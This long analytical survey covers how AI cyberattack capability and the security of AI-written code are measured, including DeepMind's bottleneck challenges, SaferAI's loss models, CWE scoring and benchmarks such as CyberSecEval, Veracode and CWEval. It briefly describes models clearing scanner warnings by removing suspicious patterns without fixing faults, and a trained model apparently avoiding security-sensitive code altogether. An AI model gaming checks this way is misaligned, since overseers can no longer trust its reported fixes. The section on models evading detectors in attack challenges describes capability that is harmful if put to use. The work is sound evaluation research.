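### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the attack steps where AI would help most. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and also consulted experts and public records of major incidents. From these sources they chose kinds of attack that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

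The team describes six of these: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working), intercepting communications, SQL injection, and attacks on previously unknown flaws. Its summary gives the total as seven, and a later study that reused the list has cross-site scripting as the seventh.

For each kind of attack, the team looked for bottlenecks, stages where attackers face serious hurdles. It considered how much time, labour and expertise each stage requires, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take specialists months. If AI did much of that work, groups with less money might be able to carry out attacks that only well-funded groups can afford now. The team compared its set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, because evaluators could keep checking the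 resources each stage requires as models improve.

The team and outside organisations then wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Some require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single system, others to avoid detection, and others to reach a goal in a simulated network. The model could run up to 30 commands per attempt and succeeded if it found a hidden flag.

The team sorted the challenges into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, a coarser scheme than ATT&CK, but named many of them after ATT&CK techniques. A challenge's stage doesn't always match the technique's place in ATT&CK. For example, Exploit Public-Facing Application appears under "weaponization", the preparation of an attack, although ATT&CK treats it as a way of getting in. The study's score for a stage therefore can't be used as a score for the nearest ATT&CK tactic.

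The tested model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. The table shows the share of challenges it solved for each group of bottleneck skills.

| Bottleneck skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
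| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

These scores are out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor help significantly with a high-impact one, but models have since completed whole attacks on AISI's ranges.

The scores were also weak evidence about which stage AI helps most. The groups of challenges were probably small, since one success in 16 gives 6.25% and one in nine gives 11.11%. If those were the counts, one more solved challenge would have doubled either score. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security partly because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of error-free commands. If so, the higher score reflects the structure of the tasks as much as the model's ability to avoid detection.

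Success also depended heavily on what the model knew about the defences. It searched a file system without setting off a detector in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detector worked and in 5% when it couldn't. For encrypting a file system, the figures were 44% and 10%. To assign a probability to this step of an attack chain, an evaluator would have to decide how much a real attacker knows about the victim's defences.

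Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining the results into a "cost differential score", possibly as a weighted average across stages and attacks. An unweighted average would be misleading for a chain of steps. In the five-step example, the average rises from 66% to 68% whether reconnaissance improves from 90% to 100% or lateral movement improves from 20% to 30%. But the chance of a complete attack rises to 7.2% in the first case and 9.7% in the second. Giving bottlenecks more weight would reduce this problem, provided the evaluator had identified them correctly.

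### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and estimated losses in dollars. The team came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and several other institutions. It included Swanda, who had argued with Lukošiūtė that a model's compliance says little about risk without evidence on attackers and harm. For each scenario, the team multiplied four factors:

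Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

If 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year at the 6.5% chance of success worked out above, about 130 attacks would succeed each year. At a cost to the victim of $50,000 per success, losses would total roughly $6.5 million. Doubling either the chance of lateral movement or the number of attempts would double the losses, but a test of attack skill alone would not measure a change in the number of attempts.

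The nine scenarios range from amateurs running email scams to the most capable states stealing secrets. The scenarios in between cover data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of login details, denial of service, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each have one version for small targets and one for large, to show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims.

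Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK tactics as the steps for estimating an attack's chance of success. For each scenario, they considered all 14 tactics and kept those where failure would stop the attack. They sometimes left out Defense Evasion, because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the chance of success at other steps. They sometimes set the chance of success for Reconnaissance and Resource Development to 100%, because an attack that fails at those stages never begins.

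For some tactics, the team estimated each technique's chance of success separately. Suppose an attacker has two independent techniques with success chances of 30% and 40%. If both are necessary, the tactic succeeds 12% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 58% of the time. If the attacker can try only one, the chance is between 30% and 40%.

The model uses the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, so it doesn't assume that steps are independent. In the example of weak and strong networks, attackers who pass the first step have an 82% chance at the second, and 50% × 82% gives the correct 41%. With a third step of the same kind, the true figure is 36.5%. An expert who considered only the step immediately before would get 33.6%, which is a small error. There is no error if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that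 every earlier step succeeded too.

But experts have to account for a lot in each answer. An attacker may move between machines many times, and the model uses only one number for all those moves. It also treats each tactic as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The team first used published incident data and case studies to estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers get little or no help from AI. An expert reviewed each baseline. Public data on failed attacks is scarce because attackers don't report them and victims may not notice them.

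To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. They ruled out most of the others because those used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the scoring.

The team relied on expert estimates rather than putting either score directly into the formula. It ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, picked five, and asked experts what would happen if attackers had an AI system that could solve everything up to a given task. For instance, an expert might estimate the chance that lateral movement would succeed with such a system. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed the answers in a workshop and then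 estimated again.

Nine experts each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A simulation then drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range of losses for each scenario.

The benchmarks fit some scenarios badly. Neither tests deception, yet the amateur phishing scenario had the largest increase in estimated risk with the AI capabilities of late 2025. Claude's stated reasons included AI's ability to write personalised emails and research victims. These are sensible, but a score on hacking puzzles provides little evidence of either ability.

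### What the models found

The best AI of October 2025 raised estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude said this was because AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often gave a narrower range of possible values for attackers with AI, so the apparent fall in risk may come partly from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b*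 are the lowest and highest possible values. In an invented example, a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $20 million give a mean of $4.8 million. If Claude raises the best guess to $2.5 million for attackers with AI but narrows the range to between $1.5 million and $5 million, the mean drops to $2.75 million.

The human experts and Claude both made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the total is about 11 times smaller. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The nine experts also disagreed widely with one another about quantities, especially for the harder benchmark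 tasks.

Murray and colleagues found that Execution, Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation contributed most to the change in attackers' chance of success. This ranking depends partly on the model's design. In scenarios that set the chance of success for Resource Development to 100%, that tactic can't improve, so it can't appear in the ranking however much AI helps with it. Yet most of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for preparation. The model is supposed to count the benefit of better preparation in later steps or in the number of attempts, but then a reader can't tell from the ranking that AI helped attackers prepare.

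The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities and that defenders don't respond with new measures of their own. They can't handle an attack that nobody carries out today, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. (Anthropic's ARiES score avoids this by adding its components.)

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results may still help with setting priorities. Even that seems optimistic for the eight scenarios that relied on Claude, since the width of Claude's ranges could turn an increase into a decrease. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. Someone who rejects one of these loss estimates can point to a particular factor and propose another value, which may be harder to do with a verdict of "moderate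 risk".

### The CWE Top 25 formula

MITRE's Top 25 ranking also multiplies how often a weakness appears by how severe the resulting vulnerabilities are. Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) applies the formula to 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025.

Frequency = (count for this weakness − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

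Severity = (average CVSS for this weakness − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

Score = frequency × severity × 100

In an invented dataset, counts run from 10 to 4,010 and CVSS scores from 2 to 10. A common, mild weakness has 3,010 records and an average CVSS of 5, which gives it a frequency of 0.75, a severity of 0.375 and a score of 28.1. A rare, severe weakness has 110 records and an average CVSS of 9, which gives it a frequency of 0.025, a severity of 0.875 and a score of 2.2. If all 110 of those vulnerabilities had the maximum CVSS of 10, the score would still be only 2.5.

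In the real data, too, frequency largely decided the ranking, because counts ranged from 1 to 4,740 while CVSS scores cannot exceed 10. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) notes that cross-site scripting ranked second that year although it had the lowest average severity on the list, 5.73.

Galhardo, Bojanova and colleagues raised this objection in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) and proposed taking the logarithm of each count twice, which shrinks the gaps between large counts. In the invented dataset, that change alone would give the common weakness a score of 36.5 and the rare one 48.7, reversing their order. MITRE tried a version of the method and agreed that the criticism seemed to apply, but the 2025 edition still uses the original formula.

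MITRE gives rare weaknesses low scores because a list meant to change developers' habits shouldn't highlight mistakes they seldom make. That is reasonable for deciding what to teach programmers, but it is a poor reason to use the score to measure how dangerous one flaw is.

The counts also depend on how people label vulnerabilities. Until 2025, MITRE converted every label to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses, often replacing a specific label with a broader one. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) had 219 records in the 2025 data. Under the old method it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed in the Top 25.

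Search effort also affects the counts, since some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that more than 67,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-September 2026, and that AI-assisted research was driving the growth. If AI tools are especially good at finding one type of flaw, that type could rise in the ranking even if programmers make the mistake no more often than before.

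### Counting weaknesses in AI-written code

A count of CWE findings in AI-written code doesn't include severity, so it is an even worse measure of danger than the Top 25 score. MITRE gives the example of a web application with many cross-site scripting flaws and a single case of weak authentication that could compromise the whole application. A count would make the scripting flaws look like the bigger problem.

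Weighting each finding by its Top 25 score would not solve this, because the score already includes how common the weakness is in published software. The calculation would count frequency twice, once in the AI model's code and once in published software. Using only the average CVSS score would avoid this, but the severity of a particular flaw depends on what the program does and who can reach it.

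A flaw's severity also differs from the likelihood that anyone will exploit it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, compared CVSS with EPSS, which estimates that likelihood. According to @IT's *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, 392 of the security advisories in GitHub's 2025 data were critical by CVSS but only 11 were critical by EPSS.

Records of exploitation would be a better guide to risk, but most weaknesses have few. MITRE (2025) also ranks weaknesses using only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. This ranking stops at ten because the eleventh weakness had only four records, and one more could change the order.

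Estimating danger requires knowing how likely each flaw is to be exploited and how much damage would result. Suppose one model's code has 40 flaws, each with a 0.1% chance per year of an attack that causes $1,000 in losses. The expected loss is $40 a year. Another model's code has only one flaw, but it has a 2% chance per year of an attack that causes $500,000 in losses. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, 250 times as much. Evaluators rarely know these probabilities and losses for code written in a test, because nobody has deployed it.

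## Code tests scored by static analysis

Most published counts of weaknesses in AI-written code come from static analysis, because a scanner can search thousands of programs without running them. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, soon after GitHub released it in June 2021.

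### From a CWE entry to a failure rate

The team started from the 2021 CWE Top 25 and wrote three scenarios for each weakness it could test. Each scenario is a short, unfinished program that a programmer could complete safely or unsafely. The team took some scenarios from the examples in MITRE's CWE entries and some from the documentation of CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, and invented the rest.

One of the weaknesses is CWE-502, in which a program converts outside data into objects without checking that the data is safe. A common Python library for reading YAML, a text format for data, has a safe loading function and others that a malicious file can abuse. In one scenario, the unfinished program has to receive YAML over the web and return the "name" field. Copilot suggested up to 25 ways to finish it. The team put each suggestion into the program and dropped duplicates and any that wouldn't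 compile, which left 19 programs. They then ran a CodeQL rule that looks for unsafe loading, and it flagged five of them.

The full study had 89 scenarios in three parts.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 software weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one SQL injection task | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Six hardware weaknesses | 18 | 198 | 28% |
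| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 41% |

The often-repeated claim that about 40% of Copilot's code is vulnerable comes from this total. But the rate varied widely by weakness, with 19% for cross-site scripting and 60% for path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. The overall rate also depends on how the Top 25 divides mistakes. CWE-119, a class of memory errors, was on the list along with two of its subtypes, so one family of mistakes supplied nine of the 54 software scenarios.

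The second part of the study found that the surrounding code strongly affected whether the generated code was vulnerable. With the original SQL injection prompt, six of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the prompt asked for the function "in a secure manner", ten of 25 were, a difference that could easily be chance. None of 18 programs was vulnerable when the file already contained a safe database function, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one. A rate measured on isolated snippets is therefore a poor predictor of how often an assistant will write vulnerable code in a particular project.

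Some of the team's decisions lowered the failure rate. CodeQL checked only for the weakness that each scenario was about, so other mistakes didn't count. The team also counted a program as safe unless it was definitely vulnerable, and it did not check whether the programs worked. The choice of tasks raised the rate, so the 40% is best read as how often Copilot made a mistake on tasks where one was likely.

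### What the scanner couldn't check

Pearce and colleagues left out seven of the Top 25 because their set-up couldn't test them. They also had to judge 14 of the 54 software scenarios by hand, according to *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025). Vallez and colleagues wanted a fully automatic test, so they dropped those 14. They also dropped the C scenarios, which left 17 in Python.

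The same Copilot code looks safer when only the 17 scenarios that Vallez and colleagues kept are counted. In the original results, 38% of all the Python programs were vulnerable, compared with 33% in those 17 scenarios and 46% in the Python scenarios that people judged by hand. The hand-judged scenarios cover mistakes such as missing login checks and unsafe file uploads, which are hard to recognise from a pattern in the code.

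On the 17 scenarios, the share of vulnerable code ranged from 10% to 37% across 15 openly released models. Vallez and colleagues conclude that the security of such models had hardly changed in three years. That seems too pessimistic, since 14 of the 15 produced vulnerable code less often than Copilot, whose rate was 33% in 2021. The comparison is rough, though, because the team corrected errors in four scenarios and counted repeated answers, which the original study removed. When the team rewrote the tasks as English requests and tried ten rewordings of each, the rate for Qwen3-Coder rose from 18% to 27%, while the rate for the larger CodeLlama model fell from 37% to 32%.

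SecurityEval (2022) extended the method with a larger set of Python prompts and a second scanner. LLMSecEval (2023) also built on it, with 150 plain-language prompts covering 18 CWE types and a secure solution to each prompt for comparison. The original scenarios are still in use. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) gave ten scenarios to GPT-5 and four other models, taking the Python versions from a 2023 replication of the Copilot study. They report that the replication found vulnerabilities in about 27% of Copilot's code.

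### CyberSecEval's detector

CyberSecEval, the source of the ATT&CK prompts discussed earlier, also tests the code that models write. Bhatt and colleagues built the Insecure Code Detector for this purpose, with 189 rules for 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages. They ran the detector on open-source code and turned the places it flagged into tasks, rather than writing scenarios by hand. In some tasks, the model gets the ten lines before the flagged code and has to continue. In others, it gets a written request for similar code. A language model produced these requests from the original code. The detector then checks the code that the tested model writes.

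Automatic selection gives many tasks based on real software, but every task comes from a place where the detector flags the existing code, so the original programmers' code would fail every task. Across seven models, the detector flagged 30% of answers on average. Because of how the tasks were selected, this doesn't mean that the models write safer code than people.

To check the detector, the team labelled 400 answers by hand, 50 per language. Precision was 96% and recall was 79%, so the detector produced more false negatives than false positives. A reader can use these rates to correct the detector's count. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 300, of which 96%, or 288, are insecure. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total should be about 365.

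Estimated true rate = 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79 = 36%

Sampling error alone makes the estimate imprecise. If about 145 of the 400 labelled answers were insecure, the true recall could be anywhere from about 72% to 86%, and the corrected rate from about 34% to 40%.

The correction also works only if the detector has the same precision and recall on the model under test as when they were measured. A detector's precision falls when insecure code is rarer, as a judge model's does. Suppose only 5% of a new model's answers are insecure, and the detector flags safe and insecure answers at the same rates as before. It would flag about 5.7% of answers, and the correction would raise this to 7%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected figure.

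The detector's recall depends on which mistakes a model makes. If a new model mostly made mistakes that the detector catches half the time, and the detector flagged 30% of its answers at 96% precision, about 58% of the answers would actually contain mistakes. An evaluator can measure recall on the new model only by labelling a sample of its answers.

Bhatt and colleagues found that models better at coding tended to write more insecure code. They suggest that these models learned more from their training data, including its insecure coding practices. Weaker models may also score better because they often write code that has little to do with the task, which leaves the detector less to find. The team therefore measured how closely each answer resembled the original code.

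### One model, two failure rates

A model's failure rate depends heavily on which weaknesses the evaluator includes. Suppose a model introduces the weakness in 10% of tasks where SQL injection is a risk, 20% where a hard-coded password is a risk, and 60% where cross-site scripting is a risk. Two evaluators who each give it 100 tasks can measure different failure rates if they mix the three types in different proportions.

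| Weakness | Failure rate | Tasks in set A | Failures in set A | Tasks in set B | Failures in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Password in the code | 20% | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 60% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | | 100 | 24 | 100 | 51 |

The model fails 24% of the tasks in set A and 51% in set B, although its failure rate for each type of task is the same in both sets. If the second evaluator's scanner had no rule for cross-site scripting, the rate for set B would drop to 3%.

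Real results can vary by weakness even more than this. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports on 80 tasks in which a model completes a function from a comment, with five tasks for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. Models wrote secure code in 82% of SQL injection tasks and 86% of tasks about outdated encryption, but in only 15% of cross-site scripting tasks and 13% of log injection tasks, where an attacker can slip false entries into a program's log. A test of only the first two weaknesses would give a failure rate of about 16%, compared with about 86% for the other two.

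Veracode sells security products, including the scanner that scored the test. It doesn't report the scanner's precision or recall. This omission matters most for cross-site scripting and log injection, because whether a function is safe may depend on code elsewhere that cleans up the input. A scanner that analyzes only the function can't determine whether such code exists. Pearce and colleagues counted unclear cases as safe. If Veracode's scanner counts them as unsafe, that could explain part of the high failure rates.

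Veracode puts the overall pass rate at 55% and concludes that "nearly half of all AI-generated code" contains known vulnerabilities when nobody asks for secure code. The test can't support this conclusion because its tasks are divided equally among four weaknesses, unlike ordinary programming. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Since each weakness has the same number of tasks, the overall rate should equal the average of the four weakness rates, which is 49%. The average of the four language rates is about 52%. The published figures may cover different groups of models, but Veracode doesn't explain the difference.

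According to Veracode, security scores have stayed between 45% and 55% since 2023, while the share of code with correct syntax rose from about 50% to 95%. The flat average combines different trends, since Veracode had earlier found models improving on SQL injection and encryption but apparently getting worse on the other two weaknesses. Veracode attributes the failures to a basic limitation of current language models, which it believes can't reliably follow data through a program. Its own results cast doubt on this explanation, because GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70% to 72% of tasks. Even if they passed every SQL injection and encryption task, they must also have passed at least 40% of the others.

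### Different scanners, different results

In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) tested C and C++ code, in which memory errors are common. They wrote 84 prompts based on CWE entries for the two languages and gave them to ten models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once with an instruction describing it as good at writing secure code. Three scanners checked the same code, which makes the study still useful even though the models are old.

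The scanners often disagreed. CodeQL flagged 34% of the files that Gemini wrote as an ordinary assistant, the highest share of the ten models. Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, found nothing in Gemini's code, and CodeShield, an open-source tool from the Meta project that produced CyberSecEval, flagged 4%. The order of the models also depended on the scanner. CodeQL flagged more of Phi-3's files than Llama 3's (19 against 12), but CodeShield flagged none of Phi-3's and four of Llama 3's.

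What a scanner finds depends largely on its rules. Snyk Code had rules for 31 CWE types in C and C++, and CodeShield had 23 rules for the two languages. A scanner won't find a weakness it has no rule for, however common that weakness is. Scanners can also miss code for technical reasons. CodeQL can analyse C and C++ only if the code compiles, but Shahid and colleagues divided the number of flagged files by all the files a model wrote, so files that didn't compile lowered the rate. Llama 2 had the lowest CodeQL rate, 5%, when told to write secure code. But it wrote code for only 62 of the 84 prompts and was among the models with the most files that didn't compile, so its low rate is weak evidence that its code was safe.

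Across the ten models, CodeQL reported 37 CWE types in the ordinary code and 29 in the code written with the security instruction. These totals partly reflect how CodeQL labels its findings. For GPT-3.5, it reported 44 cases of CWE-252 (not checking the result of an operation) and 44 of CWE-253 (checking it incorrectly). The two counts match almost exactly for every model, probably because one rule carries both labels. Different scanners can also give similar errors different labels. No CWE type appeared in the results of all three scanners, but each reported memory-buffer errors under its own set of CWE numbers, so they may have agreed more often than the labels suggest.

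Rules can also flag safe code. MD5, an old way to compute a short fingerprint of data, is unsafe for protecting passwords but adequate for finding duplicate photos. A rule that forbids MD5 everywhere would flag both uses. Other findings are correct but trivial. For example, ignoring a failed attempt to read a number is a real mistake, but in a small practice program it may only cause meaningless output. Vallez and colleagues cite a newer benchmark, CWEval, for the criticism that the criteria in such tests can be both too strict and too loose.

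Using several scanners catches more weaknesses but adds false alarms. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence if they use the same scanner. Among the studies that *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reviews, five used CodeQL to check security and four used Bandit, a scanner for Python. If CodeQL misses a type of weakness, that would affect all five in the same way.

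### When the model sees the scanner's findings

Developers can give a scanner's findings to a model and ask it to repair the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this with four Claude models and 26 LLMSecEval prompts for Python. Surikov chose nine weaknesses partly because CodeQL and Bandit could detect them. A second language model reviewed each program and the first then tried to repair it, which reduced the scanners' findings by 42% on average. When the first model also received the findings from CodeQL and Bandit, they fell by 57%.

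However, the same two scanners checked the repairs. A model that had seen their warnings could clear them by removing the suspicious pattern without fixing the fault, so the scanners alone can't show whether the extra improvement is partly or wholly real. Training a model to avoid a scanner's warnings carries the same risk. A different scanner or a human reviewer would provide a better check. Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced a type of finding that wasn't there before.

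### Whole applications

Short tasks leave out many of the decisions that go into a complete program. Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* asked 16 models to build the same expense-management application, with logins, file uploads, payments and a database. Each model built it ten times in each of 11 programming frameworks, for a total of 1,760 codebases. Three open-source scanners, Semgrep, Bearer and Bandit, searched the code, and an AI agent then checked whether each finding was a false alarm.

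This left more than 27,000 findings of 86 CWE types, or about 15 per codebase. Secure Code Warrior (2026) classes 4.3 of those 15 as severe. Nearly a third of all findings, 8,543, were CWE-532, writing sensitive information such as passwords to a log file. This kind of count gives a lot of weight to repetition. A program that logs sensitive information in 20 places may get 20 findings for one repeated mistake that a developer could fix quickly.

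Like Veracode, Secure Code Warrior is a security vendor. It sells developer training and tools for managing AI-written code. It developed the method with RMIT University in Australia for a study of six models and 660 codebases, and later added the other ten models on its own. The test is more realistic than Veracode's because it uses general scanners and a complete application. But the false-alarm check can't recover flaws the scanners missed, and Secure Code Warrior's summary gives no error rate for the agent. Comparisons between frameworks are also uneven, because Bandit works only on Python.

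The index converts each model's results to a score from 0 to 100 relative to the other models, with a higher score meaning fewer vulnerabilities. When Secure Code Warrior added ten models to the original six, the scores of those six changed even though their code was the same. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the code is secure, and a model's score could fall just because better models were added.

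Surikov tested four of the same models and got very different results. The table shows how often the scanners found nothing in each model's first draft, next to the model's score in the index.

| Model | First drafts with no findings (Surikov) | Trust Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.8% | 80.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 50.7 |

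Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 16 models in Secure Code Warrior's index but third of four in Surikov's test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it in Surikov's test but finished near the bottom of the index. Surikov used short Python tasks that made particular mistakes likely, whereas Secure Code Warrior used one large application in many languages and counted every finding, so both rankings could be correct for their own tasks. Results also varied within the index, where the model ranked fifth overall came last in one framework. A company choosing a model would do better to test the candidates on the kind of software it builds.

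### AI-written code in public repositories

Another approach is to scan code that is already published, so that the evaluator doesn't choose the tasks. It is hard to tell which of this code an AI system wrote. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a search of GitHub for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool. The search found 82,413 candidate files, of which 91.7% credited ChatGPT and 6.9% GitHub Copilot.

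Surikov reports that the study then analysed 7,703 files and found at least one CWE type in 12.1%, though his wording doesn't make clear whether this rate covers all the files or only those in Python. The rate is far below the 40% for Copilot in 2021. One would expect a lower rate when nobody chooses the tasks to elicit mistakes, but the models and the kinds of file also differed.

The study acknowledges that many programmers use AI without saying so in a comment, particularly at work. Copilot may be under-represented because its suggestions appear directly in the editor, while people who copy code from a chatbot may be more likely to note where it came from. A comment also doesn't show how much of a file the AI wrote, or whether somebody corrected the code before publishing it.

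*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) also used code from real projects (435 snippets, according to Shahid and colleagues) and checked it for every CWE type the scanners could find, not just one per task. The same researchers also studied Copilot and two other tools, and found weaknesses in nearly 30% of Python snippets and 25% of JavaScript snippets, according to Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues.

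These rates describe code that programmers chose to keep, so they are more relevant to published software than rates from a laboratory test. They are less useful for comparing models, because people may use different tools for different jobs and correct some of the mistakes. They also don't show whether AI made the software less secure. To find out, researchers would need to run the same scanners on human-written code from similar projects, and even then the scanners might detect mistakes better in one kind of code than in the other.

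## Code tests scored by running attacks

An executed security test runs the program, attacks it and checks what happens, whereas a scanner examines how the code is written. Evaluators who run these tests still use CWE to choose tasks and group results, but they score the code by the outcome of the attack, so the score does not depend on whether a scanner has a rule that fits the code.

### A scanner rule compared with a running program

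*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a CodeQL rule for CWE-20, improper input validation. The task is to redirect a visitor to an address the visitor supplies, which is safe only if the program first checks the address properly. The rule looks for programs that check the address by matching text with Python's "in", "startswith" or "endswith". Such checks are often unsafe. For example, a program that only looks for "shop.example" somewhere in the address would also accept "shop.example.attacker.test".

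The rule caught two insecure programs but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it flagged a secure one. A test that runs the code can give all five programs a hostile address and check whether they accept it. The four insecure programs would fail and the secure one would pass, however each was written.

CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages and covers 31 CWE types. The team designed the tasks from documentation about CWE entries and wrote descriptions that never mention security. Each task has one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure. Each also has at least two working sample solutions, one secure and one insecure, and the insecure one must fail a security test to show that the tests can distinguish them. Some security tests check more than the program's output. For example, they may detect invalid memory access in C or set a time limit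 to catch inputs that make a program hang.

Peng and colleagues call earlier evaluations seriously inaccurate but don't give an overall error rate. Their most concrete figure is that CyberSecEval's detector still flagged only 562 (29%) of the benchmark's own 1,916 insecure samples. They attribute this to the samples, which are often fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies. This makes CyberSecEval's results hard to reproduce, but it doesn't mean that 71% of its verdicts on models were wrong.

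Their test of SafeCoder, a method of training models to write secure code, shows more clearly how a score can mislead. SafeCoder's developers had measured security and functionality on separate tasks, and reported much more secure code with no loss of functionality. On CWEval, the share of CodeLlama-7B's answers that worked fell from 31% to 15% after this training, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. Working answers were only slightly more likely to be secure after the training (48%, up from 45%). Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether, which tests on separate tasks wouldn't reveal.

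### Measuring working and secure code together

A program that does nothing is hard to attack, so a security score means little unless the code also works. Suppose Model A attempts ten tasks. Eight of its programs work, and three of those also resist the attack. One of the two broken programs also passes the attack test, but only because it fails before the attack can take effect. Model A therefore produces working code 80% of the time and code that is both working and secure 30% of the time. Counting the broken program as secure would raise the security score to 40%.

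Evaluators can also report the share of working code that is secure, which is three in eight (37.5%) for Model A. If Model B writes four working programs and two are secure, its share is 50%, but its joint rate is 20%. Model B then looks safer by its share of secure code but less useful by its joint rate. Model B may have solved only the easier tasks, so a fairer comparison of security uses only the tasks that both models solved.

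CWEval reports the joint measure as func-sec@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is both functional and secure. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass everything, the estimate is

func-sec@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. CWEval averages this over all tasks. With ten attempts of which three pass, the chance is 30% for one attempt and 92% for five. The second figure is of little use to somebody who can't tell which of the five programs is secure. GPT-4o's code worked on the first attempt 81% of the time and was both functional and secure 50% of the time. With 50 attempts, the joint figure rose to 71%. The 50% is closer to what a user would get, since most people accept the first program that works.

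### Whole applications and real repositories

CWEval's tasks are short functions, whereas each task in *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and experts wrote attacks covering 13 CWE types. The attacks go through the application's web interface, as an outsider's would. In a scenario about converting ZIP files, for example, the tests check whether an attack reveals a secret or changes files on the server.

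The best model of early 2025 wrote a functional and secure backend in 35% of tasks. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The 392 tasks cover only 28 scenarios, each used 14 times, so a model that misunderstands one scenario may fail many tasks.

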